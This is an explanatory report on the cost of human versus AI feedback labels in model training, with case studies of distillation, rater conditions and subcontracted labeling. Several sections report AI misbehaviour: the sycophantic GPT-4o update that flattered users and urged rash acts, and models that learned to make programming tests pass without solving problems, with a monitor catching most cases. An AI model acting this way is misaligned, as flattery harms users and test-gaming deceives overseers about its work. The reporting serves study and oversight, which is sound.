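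DeepSeek reported that the computing to turn its existing V3 model into R1 cost $294,000, assuming $2 per chip-hour. V3 itself judged answers for helpfulness, which no program could check, producing 66,000 preference pairs. At $5 each, human labels for those pairs would have cost $330,000, more than the computing. Price could easily have influenced the choice to use V3 as the judge, although DeepSeek didn't cite it.

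The Allen Institute cited quality as a reason for using verifiable rewards in Tulu 3. When its researchers added a reward model's scores to the correct-answer check, the results got worse, apparently because the scores were noisy. The institute bought no human data for the project, yet Lambert, who worked on it, estimates in Interconnects that the project cost more than $1 million.

### Rubrics, environments and in-house teachers

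By 2025, developers were looking for ways to use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can't check. For Kimi K2, released in July 2025, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had the model compare its own answers using rubrics. The model also practised with more than 20,000 synthetic software tools that Moonshot built and more than 3,000 real ones. Moonshot's researchers listed cost, complexity and privacy among the reasons why realistic environments are hard to build in large numbers.

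DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 describes about 85,000 tasks for agents and more than 1,800 environments that the lab generated automatically. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain heard from vendors, buying 85,000 tasks would have cost between $17 million and $170 million, so the saving is large even for a well-funded lab. DeepSeek's stated reason for generating the tasks was that agents needed more varied practice to cope with unfamiliar tools. For general questions, DeepSeek used a judge model that applied a separate rubric to each prompt.

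Google reported a similar mixture for Gemini 2.5 in 2025. It put more compute into reinforcement learning, used both verifiable and model-based rewards, and had the model help check the quality of its own training data. Google called these signals scalable but published no counts or prices for them.

Chinese developers also increasingly use their own models as teachers. Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as examples of leading models trained with newer forms of distillation. In one common version, on-policy distillation, the student model writes an answer and the teacher scores each token. The score for a token is

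A = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a 40% chance and the student gives it 10%, the score is log 4, or about 1.39, and training makes the token more likely. With the probabilities reversed, the score is −1.39. Each token gets a score, so a 1,000-token answer yields 1,000 signals, while a person comparing two answers produces one preference label. Alibaba's researchers reported that, for one of the smaller Qwen3 models, this method worked better than reinforcement learning and took about a tenth of the computing time.

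This method requires the teacher model's probabilities, and often requires the teacher and student to split text into the same tokens. Developers who can only buy text from a competitor's model usually can't use this method. The most detailed kind of AI label is therefore cheap mainly for developers who already have a strong model or can download one.

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently put more emphasis on explaining their principles to models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution that gives reasons for most of its guidance, and reported that Claude uses it to generate training conversations and rank possible answers. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

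OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It is exploring training methods meant to teach models why its principles matter. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that OpenAI will share results later and that current models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. ifeng's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) compares the approach to constitutional AI.

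If models can learn reasons from documents and generated examples, a lab may need fewer labels for each rule. But testing whether a model understands a reason and can apply it in a new situation is harder than checking whether it followed a rule, and may take more expert time. OpenAI hasn't explained who or what supplies the feedback, so its announcement is weak evidence about how price influences the choice of method.

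| Year | Developer and model or method | Labels | Main stated reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI, InstructGPT | People, on 13,000 demonstration prompts and 33,000 ranking prompts | Following users' intentions | Reason for using one labeler per comparison |
| 2022 | Anthropic, constitutional AI | 182,831 AI and 135,296 human comparisons | Scalable supervision, fewer evasive answers | Efficiency, without prices |
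| 2023 | Meta, Llama 2 | 27,540 demonstrations, 1.4 million human preferences | Model's answers often matched annotators' | Advantage of reinforcement learning |
| 2024 | Meta, Llama 3.1 | Human preferences, mostly model-written demonstrations | Better answers, simpler training | Cited by its alignment lead |
| 2024 | OpenAI, rule-based rewards | LLM judge, about 500 answers labeled by hand | Precise control of refusals | Relabeling after policy changes |
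| 2025 | DeepSeek, R1 | Automatic checks, 66,000 AI-judged pairs | Avoiding reward hacking | Computing for retraining |
| 2025 | Moonshot, Kimi K2 | Self-judged rubrics, over 20,000 synthetic tools | Tasks without checkable answers | Obstacle to realistic environments |

### Developers without a labeling budget

Price explains the choices of small and open projects much better than those of large labs. *UltraFeedback* (Cui and colleagues, 2023) was an early collection of AI preferences in which GPT-4 rated four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. Cui and colleagues cited the expense of human feedback as a reason for using AI feedback. At the prices Lambert gave in early 2025, one comparison per prompt would have cost $320,000 to $1.28 million from humans and less than $640 from an AI.

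Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used this collection and DPO to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, in a few hours and without new human labels. Tulu 3 followed the same approach on a larger scale, with GPT-4o judging roughly 270,000 preference pairs for its smaller version. Human labels for those pairs would have cost at least $1.35 million. If the project's budget was close to Lambert's minimum of $1 million, that would have more than doubled it.

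Small developers can also get less out of human labels. Lambert's former team at Hugging Face bought a small set of preferences and failed to make it work for a different model. A rich lab can buy a new batch after every round of training, as Meta did, but a small lab may only have the money for one.

Lambert writes that cheap AI feedback opened RLHF research to people who previously couldn't pay for it, while large labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. If price shapes the choice of method, rich and poor developers should differ in this way. Nvidia is an exception among rich developers, which suggests that a company's wider business can matter more than its labeling budget.

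### The real price of a rival's labels

Developers can buy labels by sending prompts to another company's hosted model through its API, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have terms that forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing ones. A hospital could probably use the outputs to train a small program to sort its own letters, but a developer who used them to train a rival chatbot for release would breach the terms.

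Lambert suspects that companies added these terms around the time they realised how valuable synthetic data was. Meta dropped a similar restriction from its Llama licence with Llama 3.1, and he attributes the change to the benefit Meta gets when other open models improve. He reported that by early 2025 researchers worried much less about the terms, and distillation from strong models had become common. People who download a published dataset may never have accepted the terms, so it's less clear that the terms bind them.

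In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The DeepSeek accounts used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against rubrics. They also asked it to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would provide demonstrations of reasoning.

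OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. In June 2026, AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) relayed a Reuters report on a letter accusing Alibaba of the largest campaign Anthropic had found to extract Claude's capabilities. Anthropic put the campaign at 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). By September, Anthropic had attributed 151 million training queries to Alibaba, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*.

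The counts come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and supports restricting their access to chips. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, US agencies made similar accusations in a September advisory, but the disclosures don't show how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on distillation. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the US accusations as having no basis in fact or law. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate when labs use their own models.

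If the accusations are correct, they show how attractive these labels are. On the token assumptions used earlier, and at today's price for Claude Opus 5.5, an exchange costs 2 cents, so MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would cost $260,000. Coding exchanges are longer, but even if they were ten times as long, the total would be less than 2% of MiniMax's annual spending on research computing. If people had written the same number of answers at 15 minutes each, they would have needed 3.25 million hours, or about 1,600 years of full-time work for one person. No sensible lab would buy that many human answers, so the low price and high speed of model answers made a different method possible.

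The list price leaves out the cost of getting around the restrictions. A fuller estimate is

real price per label = p × m / (1 − b) + R/N

where p is the list price per usable label, m is the multiple that a reseller charges, b is the share of paid-for labels lost when accounts close, R is the expected cost of being caught and N is the number of labels. Suppose a lab pays 1.8 cents for each label, the reseller adds 50%, the lab loses a fifth of the labels, and it faces a 10% chance of a $500,000 loss from delays and legal trouble. For 100,000 labels, the real price is about 53 cents, 30 times the list price. That is still only about a sixteenth of the $8.33 for a routine human label.

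If the lab buys 10 million labels and R stays the same, the real price falls to about 4 cents. But larger campaigns are easier to detect, so R would probably rise. Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts from coordinated accounts, and is developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for unauthorised training. If these methods succeed, a lab could pay for labels that are of little use for training its model.

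Getting labels from a competitor's API can also reveal a lab's plans to that competitor. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was meant to train, and compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Some labs obey the restrictions. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. A smaller developer might find slower progress harder to accept, but it can use a downloadable model with a permissive licence as its judge. The quality and computing cost of such models therefore limit how much API restrictions can raise the price of AI labels.

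### Price compared with other explanations

The timing of adoption only weakly supports the price explanation. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that replacing a person with AI already saved 61 cents per label. A further fall in the AI price to 1 cent raises the saving only to 66 cents. Most of the financial incentive for large labs to adopt AI preferences was therefore there from the start. The improvement in AI judges since then better explains the later spread.

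Falling prices matter more for rubrics because grading with them takes many judge calls. At the 2023 price of about 3 cents per call, checking 320 answers against 20 criteria one at a time would have cost $192 for a single prompt. With Claude Haiku 5.5, on the earlier token assumptions, it costs about $3.20, so training on thousands of such prompts is now affordable.

Speed is the strongest alternative to price as an explanation for rich labs' choice of methods. The 182,831 AI comparisons in constitutional AI would have taken 61 weeks to collect from people at 3,000 a week, the fastest rate that Liu and colleagues reported for Skywork. A large vendor could work faster, but Anthropic would still have had to wait for new labels after each change to its principles. The faster method is usually also the cheaper one, so the best evidence that speed matters comes from cases like this one, where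 the money saved was trivial.

The need for consistency helps explain why OpenAI used rule-based rewards, since a judge with fixed instructions applies the same policy to every answer. The labels can still be consistently wrong, and OpenAI measured success against its own policy. The wish to protect workers could explain why labs used AI feedback early on for harmful content. It doesn't explain the methods used for mathematics or code, and Anthropic still hired people for adversarial testing in 2025.

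Secrecy has had less visible influence on the choice of method. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all buy from Mercor, an outside vendor that a lab would avoid if it put secrecy first. Labs seem to handle the risk through exclusive contracts. Secrecy may matter more for API labels, which expose a lab's prompts directly to a rival.

The limits of raters' competence, rather than price alone, explain why labs spent more on experts even as AI labels became cheaper. Mercor's average monthly revenue more than tripled between 2025 and the first half of 2026, while labs hired physicists and attorneys at hundreds of times the price of an AI judgement. Labs replaced general labelers on tasks that models had learned to do equally well, and paid much more for people who could still find a model's mistakes or write criteria for an AI judge to apply.

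This is compatible with the complementarity described in the section on economic theory, in which a cheap judge makes each expert hour more valuable. But that explanation is easy to fit afterwards to either a rise or a fall in demand for people, so testing it requires predicting which tasks will keep their human experts. A reasonable prediction is that labs will stop buying expert judgements in a field soon after models match its experts, even if expert wages fall.

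The reasons labs publish for choosing a method may also differ from their real ones. Researchers gain more credit for a method that improves a model than for one that saves money, and a company would look careless if it admitted to choosing cheaper safety labels. Small projects have an incentive to emphasize low cost, because it is part of what they offer other developers. The published reasons therefore probably understate the role of price at large labs and may overstate it at small ones.

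Published descriptions of the labels can be incomplete too. DeepSeek's researchers said their own V3 model judged helpfulness for R1. Anthropic later said it had traced Claude accounts used for rubric grading to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Both statements could be true, since Anthropic didn't identify the model that those grades helped to train.

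## Cases that test whether cheap feedback displaces careful oversight

Several models have learned bad behavior from cheap, faulty feedback, but there is little public evidence that this feedback replaced more careful checking. A lab can add a cheap signal and keep all its experts, and it can dismiss raters for reasons unrelated to automation. Each case therefore needs separate evidence on whether the feedback was cheap, whether it was faulty, and whether it led anyone to check less carefully.

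### Users' ratings and the GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

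OpenAI trains these updates with several reward signals at once, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users supply these ratings for free, so they cost OpenAI almost nothing. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If 1% of them rated one answer each week, OpenAI would get 5 million ratings a week. Five million routine human labels would cost about $42 million at the earlier price of $8.33 each.

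In that first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. After three more days of work, it gave a more complicated explanation. The update had also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

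An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose the total reward for an answer is

r = (1 − w) × p + w × u

where p is its score on the main signal, u is its score from users' ratings, and w is the weight on those ratings. A candid answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. With w at 30%, the candid answer still wins by 0.09. Now suppose that a different change, made without the users' ratings, raises the flattering answer's main score to 0.9. The candid answer again wins, by 0.10. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.05, and training reinforces flattery. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, so it could miss a reversal like this until it tested the final model.

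The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. Researchers at OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while, but the release process had no test for it.

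OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it in an A/B test, and later said that releasing it was "the wrong call". The test was a weak safeguard because its measures included thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback the model had just been trained to maximise. A model that had become better at pleasing people would probably do well on such a test.

The ratings were clearly cheap, and OpenAI thinks they were faulty in this use because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. But it called this an early assessment and didn't publish a version of the model trained without them. The evidence that the ratings displaced careful oversight is weaker. The testers did their usual work, and OpenAI didn't report using fewer testers or giving them less time. In one decision, OpenAI gave cheap feedback more weight than the testers' judgement, which was a failure of oversight even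 if OpenAI didn't cut the budget for it.

The testers' warning was also vague, and a company might release very little if it delayed every release that felt slightly off to someone. To judge whether OpenAI should generally trust its testers over its users, we would need to know how often the testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. OpenAI had released five major GPT-4o updates since May 2024 but didn't say what testers thought of the others.

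Afterwards, OpenAI promised to give human judgement more influence and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned tests for sycophancy and an optional trial phase in which users could give direct feedback. It didn't promise to stop training on thumbs ratings. In its first account, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which takes longer to measure than a click.

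### Tests that reject correct work

Faults in automatic tests are easier to examine than faults in users' ratings, because engineers can read the test and work out what it rewards. The 59.4% failure rate for SWE-bench Verified, mentioned earlier, comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The benchmark contains 500 repairs to open-source Python programs. OpenAI audited the 138 that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one.

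They found serious problems in 82 tasks. In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test, for example, looked for a function name that the task description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features the description left out, and the other seven had various faults. If all the remaining tasks were sound, the rate for the whole set would be 16.4%, so it would be wrong to say that most of SWE-bench Verified is broken.

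The audit was also much better at finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient. If a test accepts unfinished work, o3 would probably pass the test every time, so the task would never reach the reviewers. Lenient tests are a serious danger in training because they reward a model for bad work.

Strict tests can distort training too. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, the model's reasoning included details from the software's release notes, among them a parameter that the tests required. All the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original repairs or task descriptions, which they must have seen in training. A test that rejects most correct solutions can therefore reward memorization. If a lab trained on such a task, it would reinforce the few attempts that happened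 to match the original programmer's choices.

SWE-bench Verified is poor evidence that cheap tests displace careful checking, because OpenAI had already paid for a lot of checking. In 2024, three expert engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to select the benchmark's 500. Later reviewers still found at least 82 bad tasks among the 500, but they had an advantage because they could focus on tasks that a strong model had repeatedly failed.

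OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks that compares two kinds of review. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one several times, and a researcher made the final decision from the agents' summaries. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before looking at the AI analysis.

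| Result | AI agents with a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tasks where tests let incomplete work pass | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The AI-assisted review missed at least 49 tasks that the engineers considered broken. The largest gap was in tests that let incomplete work pass, which the engineers reported more than twice as often. The engineers may have been too strict in some cases, but OpenAI describes the AI-assisted labels as conservative. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so both totals could be too low.

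OpenAI adds that AI agents can now find problems that were previously too expensive to look for. If so, cheap feedback led to more checking, although a lab that relied only on it would have kept dozens of bad tasks.

Labs use these tasks to measure models, but the audit also allows a rough estimate of when human review of training tasks pays for itself. If five engineers each spend half an hour on a task at $120 an hour, the top advertised rate for software engineers, the review costs $300. If 30% of tasks are broken and the reviewers find them all, the review saves 30% of the computing the lab would otherwise spend on training. It therefore pays for itself when that computing costs more than $1,000 per task. Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 is well above this threshold, and Redwood Research's lower figure of $10 is far below it. A lab with cheap computing would need another reason to pay for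 the review, such as concern about what the model learns from a bad test.

### Models that exploit tests in training

In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that a reasoning model had learned during training to make programming tests pass without solving the problem. GPT-4o, used as a monitor, detected 95% of these cases when given the model's reasoning and actions, and 60% when given only the actions.

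Anthropic described a related problem in its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model sometimes wrote code that passed the tests it was given but wouldn't work more generally, and Anthropic attributed this to reward hacking in training. Three months later, Anthropic reported that in its own evaluations this behaviour was 67% less common in Claude Opus 4 and 69% less common in Claude Sonnet 4. It credited closer monitoring during training and better-designed tasks, among other changes.

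Both labs documented a cheap, faulty signal and showed that a model had learned from the fault, much as one would expect from the multitask argument. Neither lab reported that the tests had replaced human graders, and it is hard to see how they could have. If an engineer spent ten minutes on each of the 320 attempts in Mechanize's example, grading one task would take 53 hours and cost $6,400 at $120 an hour. The realistic alternative to a bad test is a better test or a monitor, and the labs used both after they found the problem.

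### Raters with little time or expertise

Human labels also get cheaper if people spend less time on them. At $20 an hour, cutting a judgement from 15 minutes to five lowers its wage cost from $5 to $1.67 without any AI. A lab that did this would lose careful oversight even if the share of human labels in its data stayed the same.

Google's contracted raters, who assess search results and chatbot answers, have complained about time limits for years. In 2023, raters had between 60 seconds and several minutes per task, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, relaying an Insider report. Some said they guessed which of two chatbot answers was better because they had no time to research technical subjects. In a letter to Congress described in Fortune (2023), a worker at the vendor Appen warned that the pace could make Bard, then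 Google's chatbot, "faulty" and "dangerous". A rater writing in Fortune (2024) said that Google itself set the time limits, which would make Google responsible for them as well as the vendor.

The most systematic evidence comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, for which a union (AWU-CWA) and an advocacy group (TechEquity) surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025. Sixty-nine percent of respondents had target times for their tasks, and more than half of those said the targets were often too short for accurate work. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason. One contractor on Google projects checked facts all day, with five minutes for each task. Another recalled a manager warning raters to "get your times down" or lose their jobs, since the vendor hadn't yet secured the project.

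A former worker on Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they had five minutes to read an essay-length answer, grade it and write feedback. The experiments described earlier suggest that this is very little time. Jain and colleagues' raters needed about four minutes to check one difficult sentence. Reading 1,000 words at 240 words a minute takes over four minutes, which leaves 50 seconds for grading and writing feedback.

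Some respondents lacked training as well as time. Only 13% said they had been adequately trained for every task they received. A fact-checker in Florida guessed that bad instructions caused three-quarters of poor or unusable work. That is one person's impression, but it fits Liu and colleagues' finding that labels became far more useful when annotators had better guidance and research tools.

None of this shows that Google shortened its limits. The five-minute limit in 2025 is within the range raters reported in 2023, and the two figures may refer to different tasks. The union and its partner recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. The respondents also worked for 28 vendors with many different clients. The survey is good evidence that many raters feel too rushed to judge answers properly, but it doesn't show how many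 labels were wrong or whether cheaper AI labels contributed to the pressure.

A change in Google's rules on rater expertise comes closer to direct displacement. GlobalLogic, a vendor whose staff rate answers from Google's Gemini models, had told raters to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise in, for example, coding or mathematics. In December 2024, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch report, new guidance required them to rate the parts they understood and note their lack of knowledge instead of skipping such prompts. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the task to "someone better".

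The reports don't establish where skipped prompts went. If they went to experts, the new rule replaced some expert judgements with less informed ones. Google told Engadget that raters also assess style and format, which may not require specialist knowledge. It also said that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms and that it uses the combined ratings to measure how well its systems work. By that account, the ratings are not feedback labels in the strict sense, but they could still influence a model indirectly if Google consults them when deciding what to change or release.

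### Dismissed annotators

On 12 September 2025 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, dismissed at least 500 people from its data annotation team, its largest team. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*, which relays a Business Insider report, says xAI planned to expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up* reports that membership of the annotators' chat channel fell from 1,500 to just over 1,000, so the team shrank by about a third.

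xAI's stated plan was to replace generalists with more expensive people, though the change can look like automation. The plan fits the wider growth in labs' spending on experts. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that by early 2026 xAI was recruiting accountants, scientists and even comedians. It paused that hiring in June. Bhowmik (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’*, describes the pause as temporary and links it to staffing problems and reorganisation. Days later, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported that the team still included hundreds of experts. xAI hadn't given a starting number, so it's unclear whether it reached the tenfold increase.

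Replacing generalists with specialists could still weaken oversight of everyday conversations. A physicist can find an error in a derivation that a generalist would miss, but most people can notice when a chatbot is flattering someone or encouraging a rash decision. The GPT-4o failure was also one that people could notice without special expertise. If xAI moved most of its human effort to technical subjects, it may have had fewer people reading everyday conversations and relied on AI judges or user ratings instead. It is unclear from the reports who took over the generalists' work.

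Google's contractors suspected automation more directly. Citing WIRED, Goreja reports in Business Standard that more than 200 contract workers who evaluated Google's AI products lost their jobs in August 2025, most of them at GlobalLogic. Some feared that they had trained the systems that replaced them, but many instead blamed their complaints about pay, job security and working conditions. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports a further allegation that GlobalLogic had been replacing experienced raters with lower-paid ones. Any of these explanations could be true. If an AI judge took over the work, AI feedback would have replaced people, but if newer raters took over, Google would still be using human labels, perhaps from less experienced people.

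The end of a contract is even weaker evidence. OnLabor (2024) reported that Google would end its $83 million contract with Appen for search raters in March 2024, and that it was unclear who or what would replace them. But in 2025, AWU-CWA and TechEquity were still finding people who rated Google's search results for another vendor, Telus, so at least some human rating continued after Appen lost the work.

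### Comparisons that could show displacement

To show displacement, researchers would have to compare each case with a similar one in which the lab kept the more careful check.

| Case | Was the feedback cheap? | Was it faulty? | Did it replace better checking? | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Yes | Probably, according to OpenAI | It outweighed testers in one decision | The same update trained without thumbs ratings, and other releases where testers and users disagreed |
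| SWE-bench audits | Yes, once built | Yes | No sign of it | Similar training tasks with and without expert review |
| Exploited tests in training | Yes | Yes | No sign of it | The same training run with repaired tests |
| Raters' time limits | Cheaper than slower human work | Many raters think so | No documented cut | The same tasks with randomly assigned time limits |
| Google's rule on expertise | Cheaper than using experts | Nobody has published a measurement | Possibly | The same prompts rated under both rules and by experts |
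| xAI dismissals | Cheaper than specialists | No evidence | Specialists were to replace generalists | Expert reviews of everyday conversations before and after |

Where a lab has already made a change and can't run an experiment, it could compare affected projects with unaffected ones:

effect = (accuracy after − accuracy before, affected projects) − (accuracy after − accuracy before, other projects)

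Suppose raters' accuracy falls from 82% to 74% on projects with shorter time limits, and from 81% to 79% on projects where the limits stayed the same. The estimated effect of the shorter limits is a loss of 6 percentage points. We subtract the 2-point drop on the other projects because accuracy may fall everywhere as models' answers get harder to judge. The estimate would still be misleading if the lab had cut time only on projects that were already becoming harder.

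To distinguish an effect of that size from chance, the lab would need experts to check about 730 labels in each of the four groups, or roughly 2,900 in total. At the earlier price of $212.50 for a physicist's judgement, the checks would cost about $620,000. Simpler tasks would cost much less to check, and a large lab may already have much of the data from routine quality control. Outside researchers would first need the lab or its vendor to share the original tasks, the time limits and the ratings.

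## Who bears the cost of bad labels

A lab that buys a bad label can often reject it or change vendors. Workers and users have less protection. A worker may lose pay for careful work, and a user may follow a wrong answer without knowing how it was checked. Most of the evidence comes from small surveys, interviews and untested allegations in lawsuits, so it is a better guide to the kinds of harm that occur than to how common they are.

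### Why price competition rewards speed

A lab can count the preference labels it receives, but it can't see whether the labelers read the answers, because a choice looks the same in a dataset whether it took five minutes or one. George Akerlof described the general problem in 1970, using used cars as an example. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling.

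Suppose one vendor gives its labelers five minutes per comparison and another gives them one minute. At $20 an hour, each label costs the careful vendor $1.67 in wages and the hasty one 33 cents. A lab that can't tell the two vendors' labels apart might offer both $1 per label. The careful vendor would lose 67 cents on each and the hasty one would make 67 cents, so the careful vendor would have to shorten its time limits or leave the business.

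Checking a sample helps only if the reviewers can recognise a bad label. If a share z of the labels is bad and a reviewer recognises a bad one with probability d, the chance that m randomly chosen labels raise no alarm is

(1 − z × d)^m

If 10% of the labels are bad and reviewers recognise half of the bad ones they see, they have a 0.6% chance of finding none in a sample of 100. If they lack the expertise and recognise only 2% of the bad ones, that chance rises to 82%. Preference labels are especially hard to check because a labeler who clicks at random still picks the better answer half the time.

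Large clients can also push prices down. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, an article for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, Silva counts at least 30 companies that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some vendors get between 14% and 48% of their revenue from a single client, while the clients use several vendors and can move work among them. Telus, one of these vendors, lists the loss of major contracts as a business risk and notes that clients may press for lower prices.

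### An order worth 5 million yuan

One Chinese order shows how little of a label's price can reach the person who makes it. According to Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), which 虎嗅网 republished, a leading AI developer in Beijing ordered 100,000 question-and-answer items on law, medicine and programming at 50 yuan each. The main contractor kept about 40% of the money and passed the work to regional subcontractors. The subcontractors kept about half of what they received and passed the work to campus agents and organisers of part-time workers, who gave it to students at less selective colleges.

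| Who handled the order | Received per item | Paid out per item | Kept on 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main contractor | 50 yuan | 30 yuan | 2 million yuan |
| Regional subcontractor | 30 yuan | 12 to 15 yuan | 1.5 to 1.8 million yuan |
| Campus agents and organisers | 12 to 15 yuan | 1.5 to 3 yuan | 0.9 to 1.35 million yuan |
| Students | 1.5 to 3 yuan | – | 150,000 to 300,000 yuan |

Even if students had made every item, as the last column assumes, they would have received only 3% to 6% of the developer's money. To earn 20 yuan an hour, a student would have had to finish a legal or medical item every 4.5 to 9 minutes.

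But the students apparently made few of the items. Z Finance reports that buyers usually check 3% to 5% of a delivery, so the subcontractors prepared the first 5% carefully and generated the rest with scripts. If only the first 5,000 items were usable, each one cost the developer 1,000 yuan (about $143), roughly two-thirds of the earlier estimate for a physicist's judgement.

A random check should have exposed this, since about 2,850 of 3,000 randomly chosen items would have come from the scripts. The scheme could therefore work only if the developer took its sample from the start of the delivery, or if its reviewers couldn't tell scripted items from real ones. Random sampling would solve the first problem with almost no extra effort, but solving the second would require reviewers who know law and medicine.

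Z Finance credits the account to the Chinese technology publication 硅星人, and neither the developer nor the contractors are named, so it's unclear how typical the order was. In the same article, Jinyan Su, a post-training researcher with a doctorate from Cornell, writes more broadly that a few leading vendors do hire experts, but nearly all the small start-ups sell synthetic data that a person has checked only briefly, if at all. A lab can therefore pay the price of human labels for AI labels without having chosen to use AI feedback.

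### When labelers use AI themselves

Individual labelers can also substitute a language model's work for their own. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise research abstracts. From keystrokes and the style of the text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model. They warned that the result might not apply to tasks for which language models are less useful.

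A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that about 30% of workers used language models when they had no instructions about AI. Asking them not to use it and making copying harder cut that by about half. The AI-assisted summaries resembled one another but were good, so a buyer who checked only quality might not have objected.

Newer estimates are scarce and come from research surveys rather than labeling for AI labs. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero report that 34% of participants from an online research platform said they had used language models to help answer open-ended questions. The figure is self-reported, so the true share could be higher. Models have improved greatly since these studies, which makes using them more tempting, but vendors now also monitor workers more closely.

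None of these studies measured preference labels. A worker who pastes two answers into a chatbot and clicks on its choice leaves no text to analyse. The worker can also save a lot of time for little money, since one short vote from the cheapest AI judge costs about a twentieth of a cent at the prices given earlier.

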